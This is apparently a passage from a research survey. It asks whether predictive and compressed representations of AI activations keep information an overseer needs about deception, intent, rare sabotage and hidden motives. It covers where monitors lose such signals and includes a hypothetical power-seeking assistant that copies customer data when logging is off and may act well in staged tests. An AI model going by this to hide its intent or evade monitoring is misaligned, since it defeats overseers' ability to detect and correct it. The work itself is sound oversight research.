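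The failure occurs because an encoder can copy a few values from the background, and the predictor can then forecast without error that they will stay the same. Backgrounds differ between sequences, so the representations also vary enough to satisfy the penalty. The total loss is therefore zero even though the representations omit the dot. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a model trained on dashboard-camera videos might similarly represent the clouds and neglect the traffic.

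In *Predictive Information Accelerates Learning in RL*, Lee, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained a code to compress the past while predicting the future. In one task, a simulated arm had to reach a target that stayed in one place during each episode. The code captured the target's position but not the arm's pose. The training loss only required the code to distinguish the true future from the futures of other episodes, and the target's position was enough for that. When they randomly shifted the images by up to four pixels, without changing the size of the code, it captured both the target's position and the arm's pose.

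The problem persists in newer systems. In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) compared world models (networks that learn to forecast an environment) on the video game Pong. One recent model, LeWM, represented the score almost perfectly, with an error of 0.002, but its errors for the ball and the bats were about 1.0, roughly what a model with no information about them would get. Their method, which also represents visual changes, reduced the error to 0.12 for the ball and 0.004 for the bats, with an error of 0.005 for the score.

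A conversation also has features that hardly change, such as its language, its format and the user's writing style. These are most likely to crowd out other information when a method learns its prediction target along with the variables, because the encoder can then make the target easier to predict by favoring these features. Predictive Concept Decoders predict the text itself, which the encoder can't change, so they have reason to keep a constant feature only if it helps predict the words. Constant features often do help, so a short-lived change of plan still has to compete with them for space.

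### Unpredictable features that help to predict something else

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, tested a feature at the opposite extreme, a patch in the corner of a small image that was randomly on or off at each step. The rest of the image changed predictably. The patch determined which action would earn a reward, so choosing the right action required knowing whether the patch was on. A linear probe on the JEPA's representation detected this with 51% accuracy, no better than guessing, although the representation was otherwise rich and used dozens of dimensions.

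When Pendharkar increased the representation from 16 to 1,024 dimensions, accuracy rose only from 51% to 56%. A reconstruction objective retained the patch perfectly, but it also retained every irrelevant distractor. Training the representation to predict rewards as well made it retain the patch selectively, and labelling 2% of the steps with their rewards was enough to reach 77% accuracy. Those labels are easy to get in a simulation where the experimenter sets the rewards, but for deception, people might not be able to label even 2% of the steps reliably.

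The patch was an extreme case, because its present state revealed nothing about any part of the next image. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, point out that an unpredictable feature may still help to predict others. A traffic light may change at random, but its colour shows whether a waiting cyclist will move. They prove that an ideally trained JEPA selects features as a set. If $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values at time $t$ of all the features in a set $S$, training favours the set with the largest

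$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

among the sets that fit the representation's capacity. Including the traffic light adds an unpredictable item to the next step, but it can also make the cyclist easier to predict. If the gain is large enough, the light stays in.

They tested this with collages containing two photographs and a random two-valued light. At each step, a new photograph replaced one of the two, and the experimenters varied how often the light determined which one was replaced. The more often it did, the more accurately a probe could read the light's state from the representation, even though the light's next state was still equally likely to be either value.

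This changes how the toy calculation applies to intent, because the calculation assumed that intent was independent of topic and useful only for predicting itself. An intent that affects an agent's next ten actions would help to predict all of them, so it could be worth keeping even if it soon changed. A lie that shapes the rest of a conversation resembles the traffic light, while one that doesn't affect what follows is closer to Pendharkar's patch.

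A compressed predictor selects features in sets, so changing some features can also make it lose information about others. A rule about single features would miss this risk. In another experiment, Levy and colleagues used two pairs of photographs. When they made one pair better at predicting itself, the representation kept more of that pair and less of the other, which they had not changed. By the same logic, an overseer who added highly regular tool logs to a monitor's input might lose information about something unrelated to the logs.

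But the same dependence also offers a way to preserve a property that nobody can label. Levy and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded the model for reconstructing one photograph. At the term's highest setting, a second photograph that the first helped to predict became almost as easy to read as the first, although the model never had to reconstruct it. An overseer could try this with something checkable that is related to deception, such as whether an agent actually made a tool call it reported. The evidence so far comes from representations with only three dimensions, and this result comes from one training run per setting, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its likely size in a language model.

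### Rare events

A property can be perfectly predictable and still contribute little because it hardly ever varies. Consider a flag that is on at one step in 1,000. Its entropy is

$$0.001\log_2\frac{1}{0.001}+0.999\log_2\frac{1}{0.999}\approx0.0114\ \text{bits}$$

compared with 1 bit for a variable that is on half the time. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so knowing the flag improves the forecast by at most 0.0114 bits per step on average, even if everything changes when it comes on. If there is room for only one of the two variables, and the common one is any good for prediction, the best predictor drops the flag. It makes no difference whether the flag marks a spelling mistake or an attempt to copy the model's weights to an outside server.

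The loss comes from limited capacity or noise, not from rarity alone. If both variables persist perfectly, each bit stored about either one provides a full bit about the future, so any $\beta$ above 1 keeps both. Noise does more damage to the rare variable. Suppose the next step shows the wrong value of each variable 1% of the time. The common variable still provides 0.92 bits about the next step, which is 92% of its entropy. The flag provides 0.0064 bits, or 56% of its entropy, because false alarms outnumber real ones by about ten to one.

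A sparse bottleneck penalizes rare properties less than this calculation suggests. A feature in a Predictive Concept Decoder takes up one of the 16 places only on tokens where it is active, so a rare feature takes up no space the rest of the time. It still needs its own dictionary entry, and the property must appear often enough in training for the model to learn one.

#### Concept frequency and dictionary size

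Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs to reconstruct Claude 3 Sonnet's activations and measured how a concept's frequency affected whether the SAEs had a feature for it. They took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones usually had none.

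In all three SAEs, a concept became more likely than not to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live features, meaning those active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. The largest SAE had about 12 million live features among its 34 million, so its threshold was a little under one appearance in 12 million tokens. By this rule, the flag in the toy calculation would probably have its own feature in a dictionary of a few thousand features. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Sabotage would be that rare if an agent sabotaged one task in a million, each task had 1,000 tokens, and the relevant concept appeared on only one token of each sabotaged task.

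This extrapolation is limited because Templeton and colleagues counted single words, whereas sabotage can take many forms. A model might represent all of these forms with one common feature, or each with a separate rare one. It may also represent a concept that lacks its own feature as a combination of other features.

The obvious remedy, a larger dictionary, would require far more compute. Going from 12 million to a billion live features is roughly an 80-fold increase, and Templeton and colleagues expect the training data to grow in proportion if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept. Compute depends on the product of the two, so it would rise several thousandfold. Larger dictionaries also wasted more of their capacity. The share of dead features was 2% in the smallest of the three SAEs and 65% in the largest, though better training might reduce it.

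Changing the data takes less work. If researchers sample the rare steps so heavily that they make up half the training set, the flag's entropy rises from 0.0114 bits to 1 bit. They could use records of deliberate attempts to provoke misconduct, without labelling individual tokens. But they have to know roughly where the rare events are, so the method works only for dangers people have already thought of. It's also unclear how much reweighting would help. The SAEs' training data closely resembled Claude's own, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' data or in Claude's mattered. If a concept was too rare for the subject model to represent clearly, showing the SAE more examples may not help.

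### Complex features take up less of the activation

Frequency is one of several properties that affect how much of an activation a feature occupies. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to report several features of their inputs, some simple and some complex. Even after a network had learned to report all of them correctly, the simple features accounted for more of the variance in its internal representations. Features also accounted for more variance if the network learned them earlier, saw them more often, or reported them at particular positions in its output.

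*Representation biases* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, reports that teaching a network the hard feature first narrowed the gap between easy and hard features but did not eliminate it, so learning order is only part of the explanation. The paper also cites similar findings from larger models trained on more natural data.

This bias matters most for methods that measure error by distance between activations. These include reconstruction and objectives that predict later activations, such as NextLat's distance term and Temporal Feature Analysis. Such a method can explain nearly all the variance and still miss a complex feature that the subject model uses as much as any other. Deception is probably a complex feature, since its definition combines beliefs and aims. Methods that predict text have an advantage, because even a small component of an activation can considerably change the words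 that follow.

### Limits on the effect of discarded detail

Every calculation so far concerns an average over the training data. An overseer often cares more about the worst case, which is the most harm that something left out of the summary could do. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a research programme to address this using renormalisation. Physicists use renormalisation to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one, for instance by averaging over blocks of neighbouring atoms, and to work out which details still matter at the larger scale.

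They want a guarantee that, given the coarse description of a network, no change confined to the discarded details can alter a chosen measure of behaviour by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. A compressed predictor does not provide this guarantee. The flag in the toy calculation adds at most 0.0114 bits to the average forecast, yet on the one step in 1,000 when it is on, it could reverse everything the model does. A related danger in physics is a "dangerously irrelevant" feature, which shrinks as the description gets coarser but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour.

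No such guarantee exists yet for a language model. Greenspan and colleagues plan to start with a toy model whose layers of detail are known, then build a general tool comparable to an SAE. They acknowledge that nobody knows the right notion of scale for a neural network, that the tool may require too much compute to run on the largest models, and that guarantees from idealised cases may weaken in practice. They would also accept a weaker, probabilistic bound, which would allow rare exceptions.

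Researchers can already run an empirical version of the test by changing only the discarded part of an activation and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes. A large effect would show that the summary had lost something important, but a small effect would be reassuring only for the changes and situations they tried. They also need to choose a measure of behaviour in advance, because a bound on the change in next-token accuracy would not rule out a large effect on honesty. Bounding the effect on honesty requires a way to measure honesty.

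## Which internal differences a predictive state merges

Even a forecaster with unlimited capacity would ignore some differences between situations, because a difference that never affects the future doesn't help it forecast. Researchers in reinforcement learning and in physics have each worked out which differences these are. Both groups start from a predictive state, a summary of the past that is sufficient for forecasting the future.

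### States made of tests

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001), in *Predictive Representations of State*, describe a system by the experiments someone could run on it. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "press the button, see a red light, press it again, see a green light". Its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations, in that order, if someone takes those actions. If $h$ is the history so far and $t_1,\dots,t_q$ are a chosen set of tests, the state is the list of their predictions:

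$$p(h)=\big[P(t_1\mid h),\dots,P(t_q\mid h)\big]$$

The list counts as a predictive state representation only if it also determines the probability of every other test.

One example is a system with five positions in a line. "Float" moves the system one step left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The observer sees a 1 only after resetting a system that was already at that end, and a 0 otherwise. A second reset immediately after the first always gives a 1. After one or two floats, the probability that a reset gives a 1 is 0.5. After three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. The predictive state needs only the probabilities of two tests: getting a 1 by resetting now, and getting a 1 by resetting after one more float. Two histories with the same number of floats since the last reset have the same predictive state, whatever happened before that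 reset.

Littman and colleagues also prove that if a model with $n$ hidden states describes a system, then the probability of any other test is a weighted sum of the probabilities of a fixed set of at most $n$ tests.

### Causal states

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, consider sequences without actions and sort histories into groups. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

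$$h\sim h'\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad P(\text{future}\mid h)=P(\text{future}\mid h')$$

Causal states provably predict as well as the full history does, and no equally accurate set of states is simpler. Any set that is as accurate and as simple must be the same as the causal states, except in how it treats histories with zero probability.

The name "causal state" is misleading, because such a state describes what an observer should expect after a given history, which is different from what would happen after an intervention. Shalizi and Crutchfield take "causal" in a weak sense from the philosopher David Hume, for whom one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first, and they loosen this to allow for probabilities.

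The definition also requires the probabilities to match for futures of every length. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random digit comes next. One who sees 1 then 0 can't tell whether the next digit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Both observers give the next digit even odds of being 0 or 1, so a method that forecasts only the next digit would merge their histories. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 for the first observer and has only a 25% chance of being 0 for the second, so the definition keeps the histories separate.

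A Predictive Concept Decoder predicts 16 tokens. If two plans lead to the same text for those 16 tokens and diverge later, its training does not favor distinguishing them.

### What the state determines

A predictive state determines the probabilities of all future events, so any property determined by those probabilities is a function of the state. If every test has the same probability after either of two histories, the histories share one state, and no function of the state can distinguish them. An overseer can therefore recover a property from an ideal predictive state exactly when any two histories that differ in the property also differ in the probability of some test.

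As with NextLat's belief states, a simple probe may still be unable to read the property. The converse applies only to the smallest sufficient state. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that any other equally good predictor must subdivide the causal states, and a real network may subdivide them a great deal by keeping information it does not need. Accurate prediction allows a network to merge two histories but does not require it to, while a bottleneck adds pressure to merge them.

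Some of what an overseer wants to know is about the past. If an agent lies about a test result and nothing later depends on the lie, the predictive state is the same as if the agent had made an honest mistake. The overseer can reread the transcript, but it does not show what the agent believed when it reported the result.

### Two systems with different motives

Suppose two versions of an assistant behave identically in every situation in the data. Version A does its work because it wants the user's task done, and Version B because it wants people to trust it with more access. Their activations may differ, but the method selects variables by how well they forecast behaviour. The probabilities below are invented.

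| Test | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a summary, it writes an accurate one | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Asked whether a backup ran, it answers truthfully | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Given a spending limit, it stays within it | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| New situation: given an administrator's password and told that logging is off, it copies customer data | 0.01 | 0.90 |

If the data contain only the first three situations, both versions have the state (0.97, 0.98, 0.99), and a probe that reads this state cannot distinguish them. Adding the fourth situation makes the states (0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.01) and (0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.90), which a probe can easily distinguish. Neither version has changed, so whether the motive is visible depends on which situations the data contain.

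Even one trial of the fourth test is informative. If the two versions are equally common, an assistant that copies the data in that trial has about a 99% chance of being version B, and one that does not has about a 9% chance.

By definition, a predictive state determines the forecast for every test, including tests nobody has run, but a training loss scores forecasts only in situations that appear in the data. Shalizi and Crutchfield's exception for histories with zero probability has the same effect, because a predictor can treat those histories in any way and still be perfect. If the fourth situation never occurs in training, the method's loss is the same whether it merges the two versions or separates them. If the situation occurs in one conversation in a million, a perfect predictor has to separate them, but almost any bottleneck would merge them again, just as it would discard any other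 difference that matters so rarely.

An overseer therefore has to add the test by building the situation and recording what each version does. Designing the test requires some idea of what goal version B might have. An overseer who suspected that its goal was to please its users would have built a different test, and might have found no difference between the versions. Version B might also recognise that a situation is staged and behave well in it. Even if every behavioural test were available, behaviour might not be enough to identify a goal.

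### Predicting activations instead of text

An overseer can also add tests by changing the prediction target. If activations count as observations, then "the next activation will be strong in this direction" is a test. When the forecaster has to predict both text and activations, histories that lead to different text stay distinct, and some that lead to the same text become distinct too.

Forecasting later activations could expose version B without the fourth test. Suppose B's activations include a component that represents its plan to gain access, and that this component is present even while B writes summaries but is absent in version A. Forecasting the text doesn't require the component, but forecasting later activations does.

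The advantage disappears if version B represents its motive only when the motive affects its behavior. Its weights might make it copy the data once it has the password, with no trace of this in its activations during ordinary work. Forecasts of those activations would then merge the two versions, just as forecasts of text did.

Predicting activations also preserves differences that no overseer cares about. Suppose one user writes "colour", another writes "color", and both get the same answer. Attention gives every later token access to the earlier spelling, so the later activations will probably differ slightly, and a perfect predictor has to track the difference. Almost any change to a history has a similar effect, so a perfect predictor of activations would merge hardly any histories, and its state would be nearly as detailed as the past. To get a usable summary, researchers have to add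 a bottleneck, which favours properties that are persistent and common.

### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether trained networks contain anything like these ideal states. They generated text from hidden Markov models, which are sources that move at random between hidden states and emit tokens as they go. An observer who knows the source but sees only the tokens can keep a belief state, a list $\eta$ of the probabilities that the source is in each hidden state. After each token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new list:

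$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of the table $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

The researchers trained small transformers to predict the next token, without showing them the hidden states, and then used linear regression to look for the belief states in the activations. Their first source, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The beliefs that can occur form a fractal. A two-dimensional projection of the final layer's 64-dimensional activations closely reproduced this fractal. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which activation, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not imposed the shape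 on the data.

The second source shows more directly what a network merges. It emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An observer can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched the distances between next-token predictions ($R^2$ = 0.31). The network had kept differences that did not affect the next-token prediction but would affect later ones, much as the models in the grid-navigation experiment kept track of their position.

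The regression found these 36 states only when it used the activations of all the layers together. The final layer only has to produce the next token, so it can merge states that the rest of the network keeps apart. A method that reads one layer, as SAEs usually do, may therefore show two states as merged when the network as a whole still distinguishes them.

Shai and colleagues did not test how the network updates its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) attributes the geometry to attention, which carries out a constrained version of the Bayesian update.

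The states a network learns need not be mixtures of a few conditions that a person could name. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) studied sources whose smallest exact description uses the mathematics of quantum theory, or a generalisation of it, instead of a hidden Markov model. The activations of ordinary transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, matched the states in these descriptions better than they matched beliefs from a conventional approximation. By analogy, the most economical way to predict an agent might not use separate "honest" and "deceptive" conditions.

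### Pretrained models and ordinary text

Language models can form belief states about sources that first appear in the prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models of up to 9 billion parameters sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 small hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions improved over roughly the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. Linear probes trained on the last 5,000 tokens recovered the belief states, with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the language model and the source. For most combinations of the two, a readout from intermediate activations also predicted the source better than the language model's own output did, which is a reason to monitor activations as well as text.

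The high scores overstate how much the models had inferred, because part of the match comes from remembering recent tokens. For three of the four families of sources, the researchers got surprisingly high scores even on sequences of independent random tokens, where there was no hidden state to track and the target was a belief calculated from the last few tokens. For most sources, scores were still higher on the real sequences.

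*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) tests a fainter signal. Gemma-2-2B wrote about 100 million tokens of ordinary-looking text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the text alone. A linear probe on this model's activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. The probe matched the ideal observer's beliefs much less closely than in the toy experiments, with an $R^2$ of 0.49.

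A comparison model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the original model's score came from recognising the current direction by its effect on recent words, and only about 0.08 came from knowing the ring. Still, next-token training had made the original model track a hidden influence that a reader would struggle to notice. This is encouraging for overseers, but Jerpelea's variable affected every token, whereas an intent may affect very few.

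In both experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B without known hidden states to look for. Levinson grouped SAE features and checked whether each group's activity formed a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Thirteen groups looked promising. Levinson then tested whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. If it didn't, the features might just cover different cases without representing a mixture. Five of the thirteen groups passed at least one of two versions of the test.

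Automatic labels for those five groups describe syntactic role, syntactic complexity and grammatical person, though some of the labels are unreliable. The best-supported group seems to distinguish first, second and third person, although the evaluator could not reliably recognise the second-person corner. These properties affect almost every sentence, so tracking them should help a predictor, but they have little to do with anything an overseer would ask about.

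### From hidden states to intent

The experiments that come closest to testing intent use simulated agents. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) connected two small automata so that each one's actions became the other's observations. Each automaton had a memory state and fixed probabilities for what to do next. A transformer trained on the record of their exchange kept a separate belief about each one's state, and linear probes recovered both with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Editing one belief generally changed the transformer's predictions as the theory required, but not for every pair of automata.

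In a version with five agents passing messages around a circle, a joint belief about all of them would need 59,048 numbers, while five separate beliefs need 40 in total. The trained transformers used about as many dimensions as the separate beliefs require. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers tend to learn separate beliefs even when they have ample room for the joint one. If this carries over to language models, an overseer might be able to monitor what a model represents about one agent without decoding everything else it represents.

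The separation depends on what the transformer can observe. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one automaton's actions, an exact predictor had to track the two together, and its belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22. The trained transformers' activations also spread over more dimensions, from 16 on average to 27. An overseer who trains a monitor on an agent's messages but not the tool outputs might similarly make the agent's state harder to isolate.

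Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint record of two interacting streams can be described as two agents in a loop, even if no agents produced it. A separate belief for each stream therefore does not prove that the text came from separate agents. There may also be several ways to divide the same process into agents, and nobody yet knows which one a transformer will learn.

The automata have memory and regular patterns of behavior, but no preferences. A belief about an automaton's memory state can be used to predict its likely next action. Intent, as Ward and colleagues define it, also depends on what an agent would have done if someone had guaranteed the outcome. Training a transformer on the automata's exchanges never requires it to predict what would happen in that case.

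Language is also far larger than these systems. Shai and colleagues used sources with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They expect that a full belief state for natural language would need more dimensions than an activation has. If so, a language model would have to compress it, and could lose information about intent even if intent affected the text.

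## Predictors that are not causes

A variable can predict behaviour well without affecting it. A barometer forecasts the weather, but moving its needle does not bring rain. An overseer who only wants a warning can use such a variable for as long as it keeps tracking the behaviour. But to change a model's behaviour by changing a feature, or to trust the feature in a new situation, the overseer needs to know whether the feature helps cause the behaviour or is only correlated with it.

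### Observing and intervening

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) illustrates the difference with small black-and-white images that influence some behaviour $T$, such as whether a neuron fires. An image can contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. A hidden coin toss $H$ decides whether there is a vertical bar. The horizontal bar makes $T$ more likely, and so does $H$, without acting through the image. The vertical bar has no effect on $T$, but it still predicts $T$ because it shows how the coin landed.

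To put invented numbers on this, suppose the coin is fair, a horizontal bar appears half the time regardless of the coin, and

$$P(T=1)=0.1+0.4\,[\text{horizontal bar}]+0.3\,H$$

The bracket is 1 if the image has a horizontal bar and 0 if not, and $H$ is 1 when the coin puts a vertical bar in the image. Someone who watches images arrive will see $T$ occur with four different probabilities, but someone who draws the images by hand will see only two. Drawing a vertical bar does not change the coin, so $H$ adds its average contribution of 0.15 to the probability of $T$ for every drawn image.

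| Image | $P(T=1)$ when observed | $P(T=1)$ when drawn |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.8 | 0.65 |

An observer would expect a vertical bar to raise the probability by 0.3. Drawing one changes nothing.

### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

Each column of the table sorts the images into groups. Images with the same observed probability form a cell of what Chalupka and colleagues call the observational partition, which merges images that give the same forecast, much as a predictive state merges histories. Images with the same probability after an intervention form a cell of the causal partition. If $\text{man}(I=i)$ means that someone sets the image to $i$ and touches nothing else, two images $i$ and $j$ share a cell when

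$$\text{observational: } P(T\mid I=i)=P(T\mid I=j)\qquad \text{causal: } P(T\mid \text{man}(I=i))=P(T\mid \text{man}(I=j))$$

The Causal Coarsening Theorem states that, for almost all probability distributions with a given observational partition, merging whole observational cells produces the causal partition. In the example, the cells at 0.1 and 0.4 merge into one causal cell, and the cells at 0.5 and 0.8 merge into the other.

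This greatly reduces the number of experiments needed. There are about $10^{30}$ black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, too many to test the effect of each. Someone who has sorted them into four cells by forecast needs to test only one image from each cell. An accurate predictor therefore usually keeps the cause and adds correlates to it, and a few interventions can tell them apart.

The exceptions involve exact coincidences. If the horizontal bar and the coin both have weight 0.4, an image with only a vertical bar and an image with only a horizontal bar both give a forecast of 0.5. A predictor merges them, although drawing the first gives a probability of 0.3 and drawing the second gives 0.7. The proof shows that two images with different effects can have equal forecasts only if the probabilities satisfy a certain polynomial equation. Its solutions take up no volume in the space of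 possible distributions, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper.

Near-coincidences do have nonzero volume, and they are almost as harmful. If the coin's weight is lowered to 0.39, the two forecasts become 0.49 and 0.50, while the effects are 0.295 and 0.695. The theorem now holds, but a researcher would need about 39,000 images of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the forecasts at the usual 5% significance level. Merging the two kinds would raise a predictor's loss by less than 0.0001 bits per image, so almost any bottleneck would merge them.

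A bottleneck can also discard the cause when there is no near-coincidence. In the original example, suppose a predictor can keep only one yes-or-no variable. "Is there a horizontal bar?" provides 0.120 bits about $T$ and "Is there any bar?" provides 0.135, so the best predictor keeps the second. Its "yes" group contains images whose effects are 0.25 and 0.65, so an experiment on one image will mislead the researcher about the others. The theorem applies to predictors that preserve every difference in the forecast, and a compressed predictor does not preserve them all.

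#### Changing the cause

Knowing the right groups is also not enough to move an image from one to another. Chalupka and colleagues trained a small network on simulated images that they had relabelled with the help of the theorem, then used the network to edit images to switch the behaviour on or off. Almost 40% of the first edits failed. After 20 rounds of adding the edited images and their true effects to the training data, only about 6% failed, and the edits changed the horizontal bar but not the vertical one.

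The observed probabilities can also give the wrong size of effect for a genuine cause. If the coin had made horizontal bars more likely too, the difference in observed probabilities between images with and without one would have included some of the coin's influence. An overseer who relied on observation could then choose the right feature but adjust it by the wrong amount.

#### Outcomes with many parts

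Overseers usually care about more than one yes-or-no behaviour. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) extended the theorem to outcomes made of many measurements. The test case was a simulated recording of 100 neurons responding to images. Some neurons fired together in a pulse when the image had a horizontal bar, and fell into a rhythm when it had a vertical one. The others fell into a rhythm half the time, whatever the image. The method sorted the recordings by how likely each was after each intervention on the image, and recovered the four combinations of pulse and rhythm that the images controlled. Sorting by appearance would have split the recordings by the rhythm that the images did not affect. In a language model, sorting outputs by the effects of interventions would ignore variation in wording that a feature does not affect.

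*Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) uses invented figures on smoking to show how grouping outcomes by probability alone can go wrong. Smokers of one brand have a 2.6% chance of dying before 50 and a 2.6% chance of living past 90. Smokers of other brands have a 2.4% chance of each, and non-smokers 0.1%. Early death and very long life are equally likely under every intervention, so grouping by probability merges them into one outcome. It also keeps the brands apart, although the difference between them hardly matters to anyone. Kinney and Watson propose grouping by expected utility instead, which makes the groups depend on what the user wants. An overseer would have to do something similar to keep a harmful outcome separate from an equally likely harmless one.

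### Which assumptions hold inside a network

We can apply the theorem to a language model by replacing the image with an activation, $T$ with something the model does next, and $H$ with everything else that affects both.

A researcher can easily overwrite one activation and leave the rest of the computation as it was, which is exactly what $\text{man}(I=i)$ requires. In most sciences this is the hardest requirement to meet, and nobody can meet it in a brain.

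The theorem also allows for hidden common causes, which are plentiful in networks. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an activation that accurately predicts whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may represent another concept that influences both, so that changing the activation would have no effect on the refusal. Reading more of the network reduces this risk. The activations of one layer at all tokens so far jointly determine the probabilities of the next token, so earlier layers can influence that token only through them. If we read only a single feature, or the activation at a single token, earlier layers can still influence the next token in many other ways.

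The theorem also requires the behaviour to come after the activation and not to be part of it. This holds for the next token but not for a behaviour that extends over a whole response, because activations halfway through a refusal already reflect its opening words.

The remaining assumptions fit less well. The method needs groups of activations with identical forecasts, but the same activation hardly ever occurs twice, so researchers have to estimate the forecasts and group activations whose forecasts are similar. This can put activations with different effects in the same group. The theorem also covers only activations that occur in the data. If two directions are always active together, observation cannot show which one matters, and switching one off may put the network in a state it has never been in.

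"Almost all" refers to volume in the space of distributions. Kinney and Watson point out that this is reassuring only if one accepts volume as the right measure of how likely a distribution is. Training does not draw a network's weights at random from that space, and nobody has shown that training avoids the exceptional cases.

Even a successful intervention supports only a limited conclusion. Joshi and colleagues argue that when researchers make a model refuse the prompts they tried by changing an activation, they have not shown that they found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the change will work against a new type of jailbreak.

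### Causal abstraction

The bar example has one cause and one behaviour. A hypothesis about deception would involve several variables, such as what the model believes and what it wants the listener to conclude, and would specify how they combine. Causal abstraction is a way to test such a hypothesis as a whole. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a network to implement a simpler model. The central condition is

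$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big)=\mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the simpler model, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\tau$ translates the network's state into values of the simpler model's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simpler model. The equation holds if intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same values as translating the intervention first and then running the simpler model.

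In one of their examples, a network sees two pairs of shapes and has to answer yes if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. A natural hypothesis has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ records whether the shapes in the first pair match, $B_2$ does the same for the second pair, and the answer is yes if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

Researchers usually test such a hypothesis with interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it would have had on a different input. Suppose the input is two circles, then a square and a star. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is no. Researchers then run the network on another input, whose first pair is a moon and a heart, and copy only the part of the activation that supposedly holds $B_1$ into the original run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now treat both pairs as mismatched and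 answer yes. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

Geiger and colleagues report that researchers who tried this on a trained network could not match $B_1$ and $B_2$ to separate sets of neurons. After rotating the activation space, they could match each variable to a set of directions. A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation by training on the swaps.

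The same paper adopts three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do the task, and the representation must be capable of being wrong. A good forecast is evidence for the first condition only. In the bar example, the vertical bar carries information about $T$, but nothing uses the bar to produce $T$. An interchange intervention tests the second condition.

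### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition does not specify which translations $\tau$ are allowed, and this choice matters. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, then for interventions that copy values from other inputs, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it.

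The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

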